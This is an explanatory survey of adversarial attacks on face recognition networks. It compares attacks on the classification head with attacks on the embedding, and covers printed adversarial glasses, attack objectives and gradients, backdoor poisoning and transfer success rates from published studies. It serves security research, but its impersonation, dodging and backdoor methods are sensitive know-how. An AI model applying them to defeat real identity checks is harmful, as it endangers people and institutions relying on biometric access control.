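# Attacks on the backbone and on the classification head of face recognition systems, and how far embedding attacks transfer

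## What are the backbone and the head of a face recognition network?

Face recognition software decides whose face an image shows, or whether two images show the same person. Phones, payment services and border agencies use it to check people's identities. Nearly all current systems use deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose parameters, called weights, are learned from example images. A face recognition network has two parts. The backbone, also called the encoder or feature extractor, turns an image of a face into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The head turns embeddings into a decision.

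An attacker who wants a wrong decision can attack either the backbone or the head. Most published attacks target the embedding, largely because of how engineers train these networks and which parts they keep afterwards.

### One photograph, from camera to decision

Suppose a woman registered with an office's door system last year, and a camera now photographs her at the entrance. In *SoK*, a study of attacks on complete systems, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) give the usual stages and their sizes. A detector network takes the photograph at 640 × 640 pixels and returns a box around the face (four numbers) and the positions of five landmarks (ten numbers). An alignment step uses the landmarks to rotate and scale the face into a standard position in a crop of 112 × 112 pixels. Another network, the antispoofer, takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels and scores whether the camera photographed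 a live person or a face on a print or screen. If the face passes, the backbone turns the aligned crop into an embedding of 512 numbers. A matcher computes the distance between this embedding and the one on file, and the door opens if the distance is at most a fixed threshold.

The stages before the backbone can greatly affect accuracy. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes an early and influential system from Google that was tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set of web photographs. The system reached 98.87% accuracy when each image was cropped to its centre, and 99.63% when a face detector placed the crop. Using the detector removed about two thirds of the errors without any change to the backbone.

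No single number in an embedding need have a meaning such as the width of a nose. What counts is how close two embeddings lie. Most systems scale every embedding to length 1, so that each face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere, and on that sphere distance and angle carry the same information. For two vectors u and v of length 1 with an angle θ between them,

$$\|u-v\|^2 = u\cdot u + v\cdot v - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

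Take u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, so the formula gives a squared distance of 2 − 2(0.6) = 0.8. Direct calculation gives the same result, 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. A threshold on distance is therefore also a threshold on cosine, and an attack that lowers one raises the other. Schroff and colleagues illustrate their system with a threshold of 1.1 on the squared-distance scale, which runs from 0 to 4. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees. Other papers use the plain distance, where the same threshold would be about 1.05.

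### Training with a classification head

A backbone gets its weights by way of a different task, which is to name people from a fixed list. One such list is CASIA-WebFace, a dataset that Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, compiled from celebrity photographs on the film site IMDb. It holds 494,414 images of 10,575 people. For training, engineers put a classification head on top of the backbone. This head is essentially one matrix W with a column for each person, and each column is as long as the embedding. To score an image against person j, the head takes the dot product of the embedding x with the column W_j and adds a constant b_j. The result is that person's logit. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, start from the softmax loss, the usual training objective for classifiers. For one image of person y, on a list of n people, it is

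$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\log \frac{e^{W_y^{T}x + b_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{W_j^{T}x + b_j}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the head assigns to the correct person. As that person's logit rises further above all the others, the probability approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting W and the backbone's weights together. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2022), a paper on training with very large numbers of people, writes out the gradient, which determines how a training step moves the embedding x. The step pulls x towards the right person's column with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the head already gives that person. It also pushes x away from every other column in proportion to the probability the head gives that column's person. As a result, the embeddings of one person's images gather around that person's column.

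The pull fades as soon as the right person wins, however loosely the images are still scattered. Deng and colleagues argue that softmax training for this reason separates the people on the list well enough but leaves the embeddings too loose for telling strangers apart. Their remedy, ArcFace, drops the constants and scales both x and the columns to length 1, so that each logit depends only on the angle θ_j between the embedding and column j. It then adds a margin m to the angle of the right person, and multiplies all cosines by a scale s:

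$$L_{\text{ArcFace}} = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

Deng and colleagues set s to 64 and m to 0.5 radians, about 28.6 degrees. Suppose there are only two people, and an embedding lies 30 degrees from the right column and 60 degrees from the wrong one. Without the margin, the logits are 55.4 and 32, the probability of the right answer is practically 1, and training has nothing left to correct. With the margin, the first logit falls to 33.3 and the probability drops to about 79%. The margin makes the training task harder than the real one, so training keeps moving the embedding closer to the right column.

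In the ArcFace paper's measurements on CASIA-WebFace, the average angle between a person's column and the centre of that person's embeddings was 14.29 degrees with ArcFace and 44.26 degrees with the same normalised loss without a margin. Accuracy improved less, from 94.39% with plain softmax to 95.56% with ArcFace on CFP-FP, a test that pairs frontal views with profiles. Two related losses apply the margin differently. SphereFace multiplies the angle, and CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine.

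Triplet loss, which Schroff and colleagues used for FaceNet, needs no classification head because it works directly on embeddings. It takes two images of one person and one image of someone else. It penalises the backbone unless the squared distance between the matching pair's embeddings is smaller than the squared distance from one of them to the other person's embedding by at least a set margin (0.2 in FaceNet).

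### What deployment discards

Most systems do not use the classification head after training. For testing, Deng and colleagues drop the layer that held W and keep only the embedding network. With 512-dimensional embeddings and the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace, W has 512 × 10,575 weights, or about 5.4 million. Yi and colleagues used a small backbone with an embedding of 320 numbers, and the last layer held roughly two thirds of the network's weights. For a million people, W grows to 512 million weights, or about 2 gigabytes, which Deng and colleagues spread over eight graphics cards. The logits also take memory, and can take more than the backbone, according to *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*.

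The head is discarded mainly because it covers only the people in the training set. The woman at the office door is not one of the 10,575 celebrities, so W has no column for her, and the head could only show which celebrities she resembles. Doors, phones and passport gates need open-set recognition, which has to deal with people never seen in training. Choosing only among people fixed in training is called closed-set recognition. To test open-set recognition, Yi and colleagues removed 1,043 people from CASIA-WebFace because their names also appeared in LFW, and Deng and colleagues removed people who appeared in both their training and test data.

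A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a model during training. Le Roux and colleagues complain that most earlier work on backdoors targeted closed-set identity classifiers, whereas modern face recognition systems compare embeddings.

### The heads that one backbone can serve

Engineers can replace the discarded classifier with any stage that accepts embeddings. The simplest is the comparison rule at the office door, which performs one-to-one verification. It accepts two embeddings as the same person if their distance is below a threshold, which is its only parameter. The false acceptance rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts at a given threshold. A stricter threshold lowers this rate but also rejects more people who are who they claim to be, so the right threshold depends on which error does more harm.

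One-to-many search compares a new embedding with a whole gallery of stored ones and returns the nearest. Deng and colleagues tested ArcFace on MegaFace, which places the right person among a million other images. The right person ranked first in 81.03% of searches, and in 98.35% after they corrected wrong labels in the test. Unlike verification, search must also handle people who may not be in the gallery at all. A distance threshold can reject them, but false matches increase with the size of the gallery. At a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, a stranger compared with 10,000 stored faces will match ten of them on average. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) proposes agreement on the top-ranked identity as a better sign of enrolment than a score threshold.

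Clustering doesn't require names. Schroff and colleagues grouped the faces in a user's photo collection by merging embeddings that lay close together. Each resulting group contained one person, despite changes in lighting, pose and even age.

An engineer can also train a new classifier on the embeddings. The system is then limited again to a fixed list of people, but the list can be chosen to suit the application. Deng and colleagues did this for a competition to find 4,934 people in clips from Chinese films and television. Ranking clips by ArcFace embeddings alone gave a mean average precision (a score for how high the correct clips rank) of 79.80%. Adding a new head of three fully connected layers, trained on embeddings of the competition's own videos, raised the score to 86.40% with the same backbone.

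All of these heads take the same embedding as input, so an engineer can replace one with another without changing the backbone's weights. But a new backbone, even a better one, generally places the same face at an unrelated point on the sphere, so its embeddings can't be matched against the old gallery. Schroff and colleagues had to train a new network specifically to agree with an old one before they could compare embeddings from the two.

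### The vocabulary of attacks

An attacker can have one of two goals. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be accepted as a chosen other person, which requires bringing two distant embeddings within the threshold. In dodging, the attacker tries to avoid being recognised, which requires moving two close embeddings beyond the threshold. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call dodging obfuscation. A stricter threshold increases the distance an impersonator must move an embedding and reduces the distance a dodger must move it.

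Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the network's architecture and weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. An attacker with black-box access has neither. Some black-box attackers send the system many trial images and learn from its outputs, but the operator may notice these queries. Others send no trial images and instead compute the altered image on a surrogate model, a different network that they do have access to. The attack transfers if the target system makes the same mistake as the surrogate.

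Digital attacks usually have a perturbation limit that keeps the altered image close to the original. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, allow each pixel value to change by at most 10 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and describe the result as imperceptible. An attack with a printed patch instead limits the area that is changed. Because these limits are so different, success rates under them are hard to compare.

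The success rate itself needs a definition, and the one by Zhong and Deng is typical for impersonation. They paired 100 source images with 100 target images of other people, 10,000 pairs in all, and altered the source image in each. For every target model they then set the threshold t at a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, using 6,000 pairs from LFW. The hit rate is the share of altered pairs that the target model accepts:

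$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\|F(x_i^{\text{adv}}) - F(x_i^{\text{target}})\| < t\,\big],$$

where F is the target model's backbone and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For dodging the inequality turns round: *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) counts the share of pairs whose similarity falls below the threshold. Since t appears in the formula, the same altered images produce a higher or lower hit rate as the threshold moves, and a hit rate without its false acceptance rate is hard to interpret.

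### Another use of the word "head"

Some papers use "head" to mean a training loss, such as softmax, CosFace or ArcFace, rather than a stage that makes decisions. *Face.evoLVe* (Wang and Xiong, 2021), a software library, splits a model into a backbone and a "loss head", and includes 13 backbones and 16 heads. *FaceX-Zoo* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a similar toolbox, uses the term "supervisory heads". The name is understandable, because the loss sits on top of the backbone in the code. But the loss determines how training adjusts the backbone, so changing the loss requires retraining and produces different backbone weights.

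For FaceX-Zoo, Wang and colleagues trained one small architecture, MobileFaceNet, with eight different supervisory heads, keeping the data and settings the same. This produced eight different backbones with the same architecture. Their results on LFW were nearly identical, from 99.55% to 99.65%, but on MegaFace they ranged from 82.95% to 90.39%. AdaCos, the loss that did best on LFW, did worst on MegaFace.

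This distinction matters in practice for attacks. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) includes four models with the same 50-layer architecture and different training losses, and treats each as a separate source and target. With one of the attack methods it compares, impersonation images computed on the CosFace model succeeded every time against that model and 99.47% of the time against the ArcFace model, but only 56.33% of the time against the SphereFace model. These models nominally differ only in the head, but their backbones also have different weights.

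## What can an attack on the classification head achieve, and where does it stop?

Some systems keep the classification head after training and use it to identify people from a fixed list. In these closed-set systems, an attacker can target the head's output directly. A label-level attack alters an image to raise the head's score for a chosen person or lower it for the person shown. An embedding-level attack changes the vector from which the head computes these scores, without using the scores themselves.

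### Printed glasses against three closed-set networks

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used patterned eyeglass frames to fool three face recognition networks. *Accessorize to a Crime* describes this attack, the best-known label-level attack on faces. Network A was VGG-Face, a published 39-layer network that recognizes 2,622 celebrities. The researchers were not among them, and a network always misidentifies a person it has no class for, so they could not test dodging on themselves with A. They built networks B and C by keeping the first 37 layers of A as a fixed feature extractor and training a new final layer on about 40 images per person. All three networks therefore have the same backbone but different classification heads. B recognizes 10 people and C recognizes 143, each including three of the researchers. On unaltered test images, B was 97.43% accurate and C was 96.75% accurate.

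The researchers first worked digitally, with white-box access. When they could alter any part of the face, every dodging and impersonation attempt against A succeeded. The mean pixel change was only 1.7, whereas printing and scanning a pattern introduced a mean error of 22.9, so nobody could have worn these patterns. They then confined the changes to a pair of glasses covering about 6.5% of the image. Dodging still succeeded every time against all three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time against B and C, and in 91.67% of attempts against A. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some attempts against A failed because, with 2,622 classes, other people's regions often lie between the attacker and the target.

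Three of the researchers then wore printed frames in front of a camera. In the last column of the table, an impersonation counts only if the head's probability for the target exceeded a threshold of 0.85 for B or 0.90 for C.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (10 people) | first | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | second | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
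| B | third | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| C (143 people) | first | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | second | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | third | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Against B the third wearer needed larger frames, covering about 10% of the image. Impersonation depended heavily on who was imitating whom. Each wearer had one randomly chosen target per network, so these figures are closer to six case studies than to a general success rate. The conditions were also mild, with no exterior windows in the room, a fixed distance and a neutral expression. The researchers computed separate frames for each network, so we can't tell from these results whether frames made for one head would fool another on the same backbone.

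Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that let customers train a classifier on their own labelled photographs. They trained one on the ten people from network B. The service returned only the three most probable names with confidence scores, but digitally drawn glasses still succeeded for all four attacker-target pairs. The attack averaged between 25 and 134 queries, depending on the pair.

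### What a label-level attack does to the embedding

The white-box attacks used gradient descent on a softmax loss, much as training does, except that the attacker adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone. The gradient shows what happens inside the network. Let x now stand for the image, z = F(x) for its embedding and t for the class the attacker wants. As before, the head gives each person j a logit, here called a_j, which the softmax turns into a probability p_j. The attacker wants to lower the loss L = −log p_t. Its derivative with respect to each logit is simply the error in that person's probability, where the target value is 1 for class t and 0 for everyone else:

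$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=t].$$

Each logit depends on the embedding through one column of W. Adding up the contributions gives the gradient with respect to the embedding, with e_t for the vector that has a 1 in position t and 0 elsewhere:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sum_j \big(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=t]\big)W_j = W(p - e_t).$$

The last step runs back through the backbone. Its Jacobian J is the matrix that holds the effect of each pixel value on each number in the embedding. By the chain rule,

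$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = J^{T}\,W\,(p - e_t).$$

For the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace, the factor on the right is a list of errors, one per person. W combines them into one direction in a 512-dimensional embedding space, and the transposed Jacobian converts that direction into changes to the 37,632 pixel values of a 112 × 112 colour image.

The attacker steps against the gradient, so the direction in which the attack tries to push the embedding is

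$$-W(p - e_t) = W_t - \sum_j p_j W_j.$$

This is the target's column minus the average of all the columns, weighted by the head's current probabilities. If g = W(p − e_t), this direction is −g, and a small image step of −ηJᵀg changes the embedding by about −ηJJᵀg. The factor JJᵀ turns the embedding's movement away from −g and towards changes that pixels can easily produce. It can't reverse the movement, because the component along −g is proportional to ‖Jᵀg‖², which is never negative.

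So a label-level attack is also an attack on the embedding, in directions determined by the people in the training set. With a plain softmax head for ten people, the errors always sum to zero, so the ten columns can supply at most nine independent directions, however long the embedding is. A head with 10,575 columns can in principle push in all 512 dimensions, but its targets are still limited because every label leads towards someone in the training set. An attacker could mix several labels so that the combined pull pointed at somebody else. But choosing the mixture requires knowing where that person's embedding lies, and an attacker who knows that can aim at it directly.

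### A target who is not on the list

The operator of the office door in the earlier example has discarded W, so changing W or the constants b_j has no effect there. A label-level attack on the image can still work, but only by moving the embedding. The attacker has to compute the attack on a surrogate model that still has its head, and that head has no classes for the people enrolled at the door.

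Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. An enrolled employee has the embedding (1, 0), and the nearest training identity is a celebrity whose column lies 45 degrees away, at (0.71, 0.71). The attacker uses the celebrity's label as a stand-in for the employee. If the altered image's embedding lands exactly on the celebrity's column, its cosine with the employee's embedding is cos 45° ≈ 0.71, and the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos 45° ≈ 0.59. An embedding-level attack doesn't have this limit and could move closer to a cosine of 1.

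A cosine of 0.71 would pass the threshold of 0.45 from the FaceNet illustration but fail a threshold of 0.75. However, the corresponding angle of 45 degrees may well be too small. If the 10,575 columns pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, the one nearest to a stranger would typically be about 80 degrees away, at a cosine of roughly 0.17. Real faces aren't spread at random, and someone who closely resembles a training celebrity will have a nearer column, so the maximum cosine differs from one target to the next.

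The attack can also stall well before it reaches the column, because the error p − e_t shrinks as the chosen class's probability approaches 1. Suppose the only other column lies at 120 degrees, near the attacker's own face, and the head uses ArcFace's scale of 64. When the embedding reaches 70 degrees, the celebrity's logit is 58.0 and the other is 41.1. The celebrity's probability is then less than one ten-millionth below 1, and the gradient is almost zero. Yet the embedding's cosine with the employee is only 0.34, below even the lenient threshold. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient keep moving for longer, but they may carry the embedding past the best point, because the loss does not include the employee's embedding.

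Zhong and Deng's test identities usually differed from those in the training data, so the surrogate's head had no classes for them. They used the labels the head predicted in place of true ones. The resulting images fooled other networks less often than embedding-level attacks did under the same perturbation limit. A stand-in label should matter less for dodging, which has no target identity. Pushing an embedding away from a similar-looking celebrity will usually push it away from its original position too, and that may be enough to break the match.

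### Backdoors tied to fixed classes

An attacker who can interfere with training can also exploit the list of classes through a conventional backdoor. The attacker adds training images of people wearing a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, and labels them all as one target person. The network learns to give that person's class a high score whenever the trigger appears. The attacker can also edit the head directly. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) describe an earlier attack that only raises the constant b_t of the target class. This attack is easy to notice because the network then misclassifies many ordinary images, and it has no effect once the operator discards the head. Zehavi and colleagues' own attack alters the backbone instead.

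A trigger learned through a classification head might still survive in the backbone, since training adjusts both. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*. They trained four face recognition models as classifiers of between 5 and 100 people, using conventional backdoor attacks, and then evaluated the models on open-set recognition. They measured how often each model failed to match two ordinary images of the same person, and how often it failed to match a face bearing the trigger to the target identity. The table gives both error rates on LFW with digitally added sunglasses as the trigger, 100 training identities and a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand. MagFace and QMagFace take image quality into account.

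| Model | Ordinary pairs missed | Triggered faces missed |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| ArcFace | 59.1% | 29.5% |
| MagFace | 77.3% | 93.1% |
| QMagFace | 75.6% | 92.7% |

The backdoor mostly failed in three of the four models. It worked better in ArcFace, and better still with a hat as the trigger and 25 training identities. The model then missed only 10.2% of triggered faces, but it also missed 66.7% of ordinary pairs. An operator is unlikely to deploy such a model, and the attacker can't use the backdoor unless the model is deployed.

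Some of this damage probably comes from training on so few identities rather than from the backdoor. In the ArcFace experiments with the hat, the model missed 97.9% of ordinary pairs when trained on 5 identities and 41.0% when trained on 100, and normal training uses thousands. The results are good evidence that an attacker can't take a small backdoored classifier, remove its head and expect a usable face recognition model, but they are weaker evidence about a backdoor planted during full-scale training.

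Voth and colleagues propose Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, a training loss for such backdoor attacks, so that researchers can develop defences against a realistic threat. One part of the loss preserves normal behaviour on images without the trigger, and the other trains the malicious response to images with it. Because an open-set system decides by comparing embeddings, this kind of backdoor has to work through the backbone.

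### Where the head is still worth attacking

None of this protects a system that does use a classification head, such as one that identifies members of a fixed staff list. Developers also have good reason to build on a public backbone, because training one from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power. If they freeze its weights and train only a new head, as Sharif and colleagues did for networks B and C, poisoned training data can corrupt only the head.

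The frozen backbone makes it harder to plant a backdoor in the head. The head receives only the embedding, so if the backbone gives nearly the same embedding with and without the trigger, no choice of head weights can separate the two cases. Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026), in *Let's focus*, measured the effect in federated transfer learning, where a server trains a feature extractor on public data and freezes it. Several clients, such as hospitals, then train the classification layers on their private data, and the server combines their updates. The main experiments had ten clients, one of them malicious, with a poisoning rate of 1%. They used images of objects, house numbers and traffic signs, so the figures don't carry over directly to faces.

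Conventional triggers, such as a small square or a watermark, succeeded less than 5% of the time on all four datasets. They mostly lowered the classifier's accuracy on images without a trigger. On one set of object images, the square reduced it from 81.8% to 75.4%. Arazzi and colleagues explain that the head still receives the features of the original class and learns to attach the wrong label to them. A3FL, an earlier method that optimises its trigger, succeeded between 10.0% and 31.2% of the time.

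Their own attack builds the trigger out of features that the frozen extractor already associates with the target class, and places it over the parts of the image that most affect the classification. It succeeded between 68.5% and 91.1% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though the server used FoolsGold, a defence against malicious clients. A separate comparison showed that placement was important. A generated trigger in a fixed corner succeeded at most 32.3% of the time, while the full method succeeded at least 72.1% of the time.

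The attacker in these experiments is strong, with access to the extractor, its gradients and the public training data. The trigger also covers much of what identified the original object, so some of the altered images might fool an unpoisoned head too, and the success rate can't be attributed entirely to the poisoning. The effect on the head did last, however. When the malicious client took part only in the first ten epochs of federated training, the success rate had fallen by only about 5% on average after ten more epochs without it.

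## How does an attack on the embedding work, and is it stronger?

An embedding-level attack doesn't need a classification head. The attacker takes a photograph of the target, computes its embedding with a backbone, and alters another image until its embedding is close to the target's. Researchers first tried this on photographs of objects and scenes, then on faces.

### Imitating another image inside the network

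Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from a source image and an unrelated guide image. They altered the source slightly so that a chosen layer of the network gave nearly the same output for it as for the guide. To find the alteration, they minimised the squared distance between the two outputs while allowing no pixel value to change by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. In one example, the altered image still looks like the original car to a person, but its internal representation is almost identical to that of a dog.

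The method doesn't use class labels, but it still changed how the images were classified. On 100 random pairs of images, Caffenet, an object classifier, never gave the altered image the source's label, and gave it the guide's label in 95% of cases. In the layer just before the class scores, the altered image was on average 88% closer to the guide than the source was. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but did not consistently give them the guide's label.

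Sabour and colleagues also compared their images with ones from an older label-level method. The representations of their own images fell among those of natural images from the guide's class, but those of the label-level images did not. This is partly because the older method searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label and goes no further. The difference still matters for face recognition, where the comparison rule requires an embedding to be close to another embedding, not just on the right side of a classifier's boundary.

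On a network retrained to recognise photographic styles, Sabour and colleagues could easily produce altered images by targeting the class scores, but the search often stalled when they targeted the layer before the scores. They suspect that the retraining had distorted this layer, so that distances in it were no longer very meaningful. Face recognition backbones should suffer less from this problem, since they are trained to make distances between embeddings meaningful.

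### The objective and how attackers solve it

Let x be the attacker's photograph, x_t a photograph of the target, and F a backbone that scales its embeddings to length 1. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|F(x+\delta)-F(x_t)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value and ε is the limit on it. For dodging, x_t is another photograph of the attacker, and the attacker maximises the same distance. It has to be a different photograph. If the attack started from the reference image itself, the distance would be zero, which is its minimum, and the gradient would give no direction in which to move.

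The formula contains no label or list of people, so it works for anyone whose photograph the attacker can get. It also contains the same distance that the comparison rule checks against its threshold. *DiffAttack* (2026), which uses an image generator to produce altered faces, includes the threshold in its loss as well. One term measures how far the cosine similarity falls short of the threshold, averaged over three surrogate networks, and reaches zero once all three would accept the pair.

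Unlike a label-level attack, this attack pushes the embedding straight towards the target's. If z is the embedding of the altered image and z_t is the target's, the derivative of ½‖z − z_t‖² with respect to z is z − z_t, so the attack pushes z in the direction z_t − z. As before, the backbone's Jacobian converts this direction into pixel changes.

In the earlier example, the employee is at (1, 0) and the attacker's embedding is stuck at 70 degrees, or (0.34, 0.94). The embedding-level push is then (0.66, −0.94). Part of this push points into the sphere, where an embedding of length 1 can't go. The part along the surface has length sin 70° ≈ 0.94, while the label-level error at the same point was below one ten-millionth. The embedding-level push fades only as the embedding approaches the employee's position.

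Attackers can use this gradient once or many times. A one-step attack computes it for the original photograph and moves every pixel value by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. An iterative attack takes small steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

$$x_{n+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n - \operatorname{sign}\,\nabla_{x_n}\|F(x_n)-F(x_t)\|\Big).$$

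If a pixel value moves more than ε from the original or leaves the range from 0 to 255, the clip operation sets it to the nearest allowed value. For dodging, the minus sign becomes a plus. With ε = 10, Zhong and Deng take 13 steps, each changing a pixel value by at most 1.

The one-step attack takes little computation, but it relies on the backbone responding to a large change as it does to a tiny one. Sabour and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source image. Images optimised on the approximation stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide. Optimising on the real network reduced the distance to 50% or less in all but the earliest layers. An iterative attack can follow the network's nonlinear response because it recomputes the gradient after each step.

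### LOTS against two heads on one network

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, brought the idea to face recognition. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis, minimises the same squared distance as Sabour and colleagues' method, but replaces the slow optimiser used there with simple gradient steps. At each step it scales the gradient so that the most affected pixel value changes by 1, and it stops as soon as the system accepts the image as the target. The method sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, so Rozsa and colleagues scored how similar each altered image looked to the original, with 1 for a perfect match.

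They used VGG-Face, the network with 2,622 celebrity classes that Sharif and colleagues had fooled with glasses. They attacked it both with its own classification head and with the head replaced by a rule that compared an image's embedding with a template for each person. Each template was the average embedding of up to 50 photographs. Twelve people served as attackers, six from the training set and six from outside it, and each tried to impersonate everyone else on the list within 500 steps. All attacks were white-box.

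This set-up directly compares a label-level and an embedding-level attack on the same classifier, with the correct labels available. The label-level attack aimed at the head's output and succeeded in about 98.4% of attempts. The embedding-level attack aimed at the target's template and succeeded in about 98.3%. For ten of the twelve attackers, the embedding-level images looked slightly more like the originals. In the clearest case, the score rose from 0.9745 with the label-level attack to 0.9867 with the embedding-level attack. Aiming at the embedding therefore gave an attacker with full access and correct labels almost no advantage in success rate, although rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

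The six outside attackers reached every target under the comparison rule, with either Euclidean or cosine distance. Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems based on embeddings are easier to attack than the original classifier. But an image fools the classifier only if it scores higher for the target than for any of the other 2,621 people, whereas it fools the comparison rule if it comes within the threshold of the target's template, even when other templates are closer. The threshold allowed a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, so an unaltered image of a stranger would match two or three of the 2,622 templates by chance. Some of the extra vulnerability therefore comes from the decision rule and its threshold.

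### A direct comparison on other networks

Zhong and Deng tested which attack works better on a network that the attacker has never had access to, which white-box results can't show. They used four backbones with the same 50-layer architecture, each trained with the same softmax loss on a different database: CASIA-WebFace, IMDb-Face, VGGFace2 or MS-Celeb-1M. Each backbone served in turn as the surrogate, with the other three as targets. The 10,000 image pairs, perturbation limit and threshold were the same as those described earlier.

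The label-level attack lowered the softmax loss for a stand-in label, the label that the surrogate's head predicted for the target's photograph. For each surrogate, the table gives the hit rate averaged over the three target models.

| Surrogate's training data | Label-level, one step | Label-level, iterative | Embedding-level, one step | Embedding-level, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 1.5% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
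| IMDb-Face | 2.4% | 2.9% | 12.4% | 19.8% |
| VGGFace2 | 12.2% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 50.7% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.1% | 33.1% |
| All twelve pairs of models | 5.5% | 11.2% | 13.1% | 27.8% |

With the same number of steps, the embedding-level attack did better than the label-level attack for every pair of models. The hit rates were highest for images computed on the VGGFace2 model and tested on the CASIA-WebFace model, where the iterative attacks reached 31.92% with labels and 65.95% with embeddings. They were lowest from the CASIA-WebFace model to the MS-Celeb-1M model, at 1.17% and 4.95% respectively. The embedding attack was about four times as successful there, but it still failed about 95% of the time. These rates are for the basic attacks, and methods designed for transfer raised them considerably in the same paper.

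Iterative attacks usually did better than one-step attacks. The exception was the embedding-level attack transferred from the CASIA-WebFace model to the MS-Celeb-1M model, where the one-step version reached 6.11%, more than the iterative one. Repeated steps can fit an image to quirks of the surrogate model that the target model doesn't share.

Zhong and Deng offer two possible reasons why embedding-level attacks do better. First, the label-level attack lacks accurate labels and must handle many classes, which also makes the surrogate less similar to the target model. Second, the embedding spaces of different face recognition models have more in common.

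### How much of the gap comes from missing labels?

Their results suggest that labels account for part of it. Zhong and Deng took their target photographs from VGGFace2 and their source photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, two of the four training databases. If these people were still in the training data, the VGGFace2 model had a class for every target, and the MS-Celeb-1M model had classes for the attackers and perhaps for many of the targets, because both databases include well-known people.

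The iterative embedding-level attack hit about twice as often as the iterative label-level attack from these two surrogates, and four to eight times as often from the other two. The one-step results split the same way. A one-step embedding-level attack beat the iterative label-level attack in all six pairs where the surrogate was trained on CASIA-WebFace or IMDb-Face, and lost in all six where it was trained on VGGFace2 or MS-Celeb-1M. An embedding objective therefore does not guarantee a stronger attack if it is poorly optimized. From the VGGFace2 model to the CASIA-WebFace model, for example, the one-step embedding-level attack reached 23.60%, against 31.92% for the iterative label-level attack.

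The ratio may also be smaller because the VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M models were better surrogates for both kinds of attack, and a ratio tends to shrink as hit rates rise towards 100%. In percentage points, the gap was largest for the VGGFace2 model, at about 25 points. The pattern is consistent with missing labels hurting the label-level attack, but we can't tell from it how much.

The label-level attack may also have used the wrong loss and too few steps. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2021), Zhao, Liu and Larson found that the usual practice of running only a few iterations had held back attacks that aim for a chosen class. They also made these attacks transfer much better by replacing the softmax loss with one that simply raises the target's logit. *S⁴ST* (2024) attributes the weakness of the softmax loss to the fading gradient described earlier, and calls the logit loss a direct solution.

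For faces, this logit loss is nearly an embedding-level attack. The target's logit is W_t · z + b_t, so raising it always pushes the embedding z along the target's column W_t, whatever probabilities the head gives. If the head scales both embeddings and columns to length 1 and drops the constants, the logit is the cosine between z and W_t, and maximising it minimises the distance between them. The two attacks then differ only in what they move z towards, which is W_t for the logit loss and the embedding of a photograph for the embedding attack. If the target was in the training set, training has already placed the photograph's embedding near W_t.

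Zhong and Deng did not test a logit loss. Their label-level attack used only the sign of the gradient, which reduces the effect of fading gradients, but it stopped after 13 steps. Running the embedding-level attack for up to 1,500 steps hardly changed its hit rate, so stopping early had probably not weakened it. The label-level attack might have gained more from extra steps.

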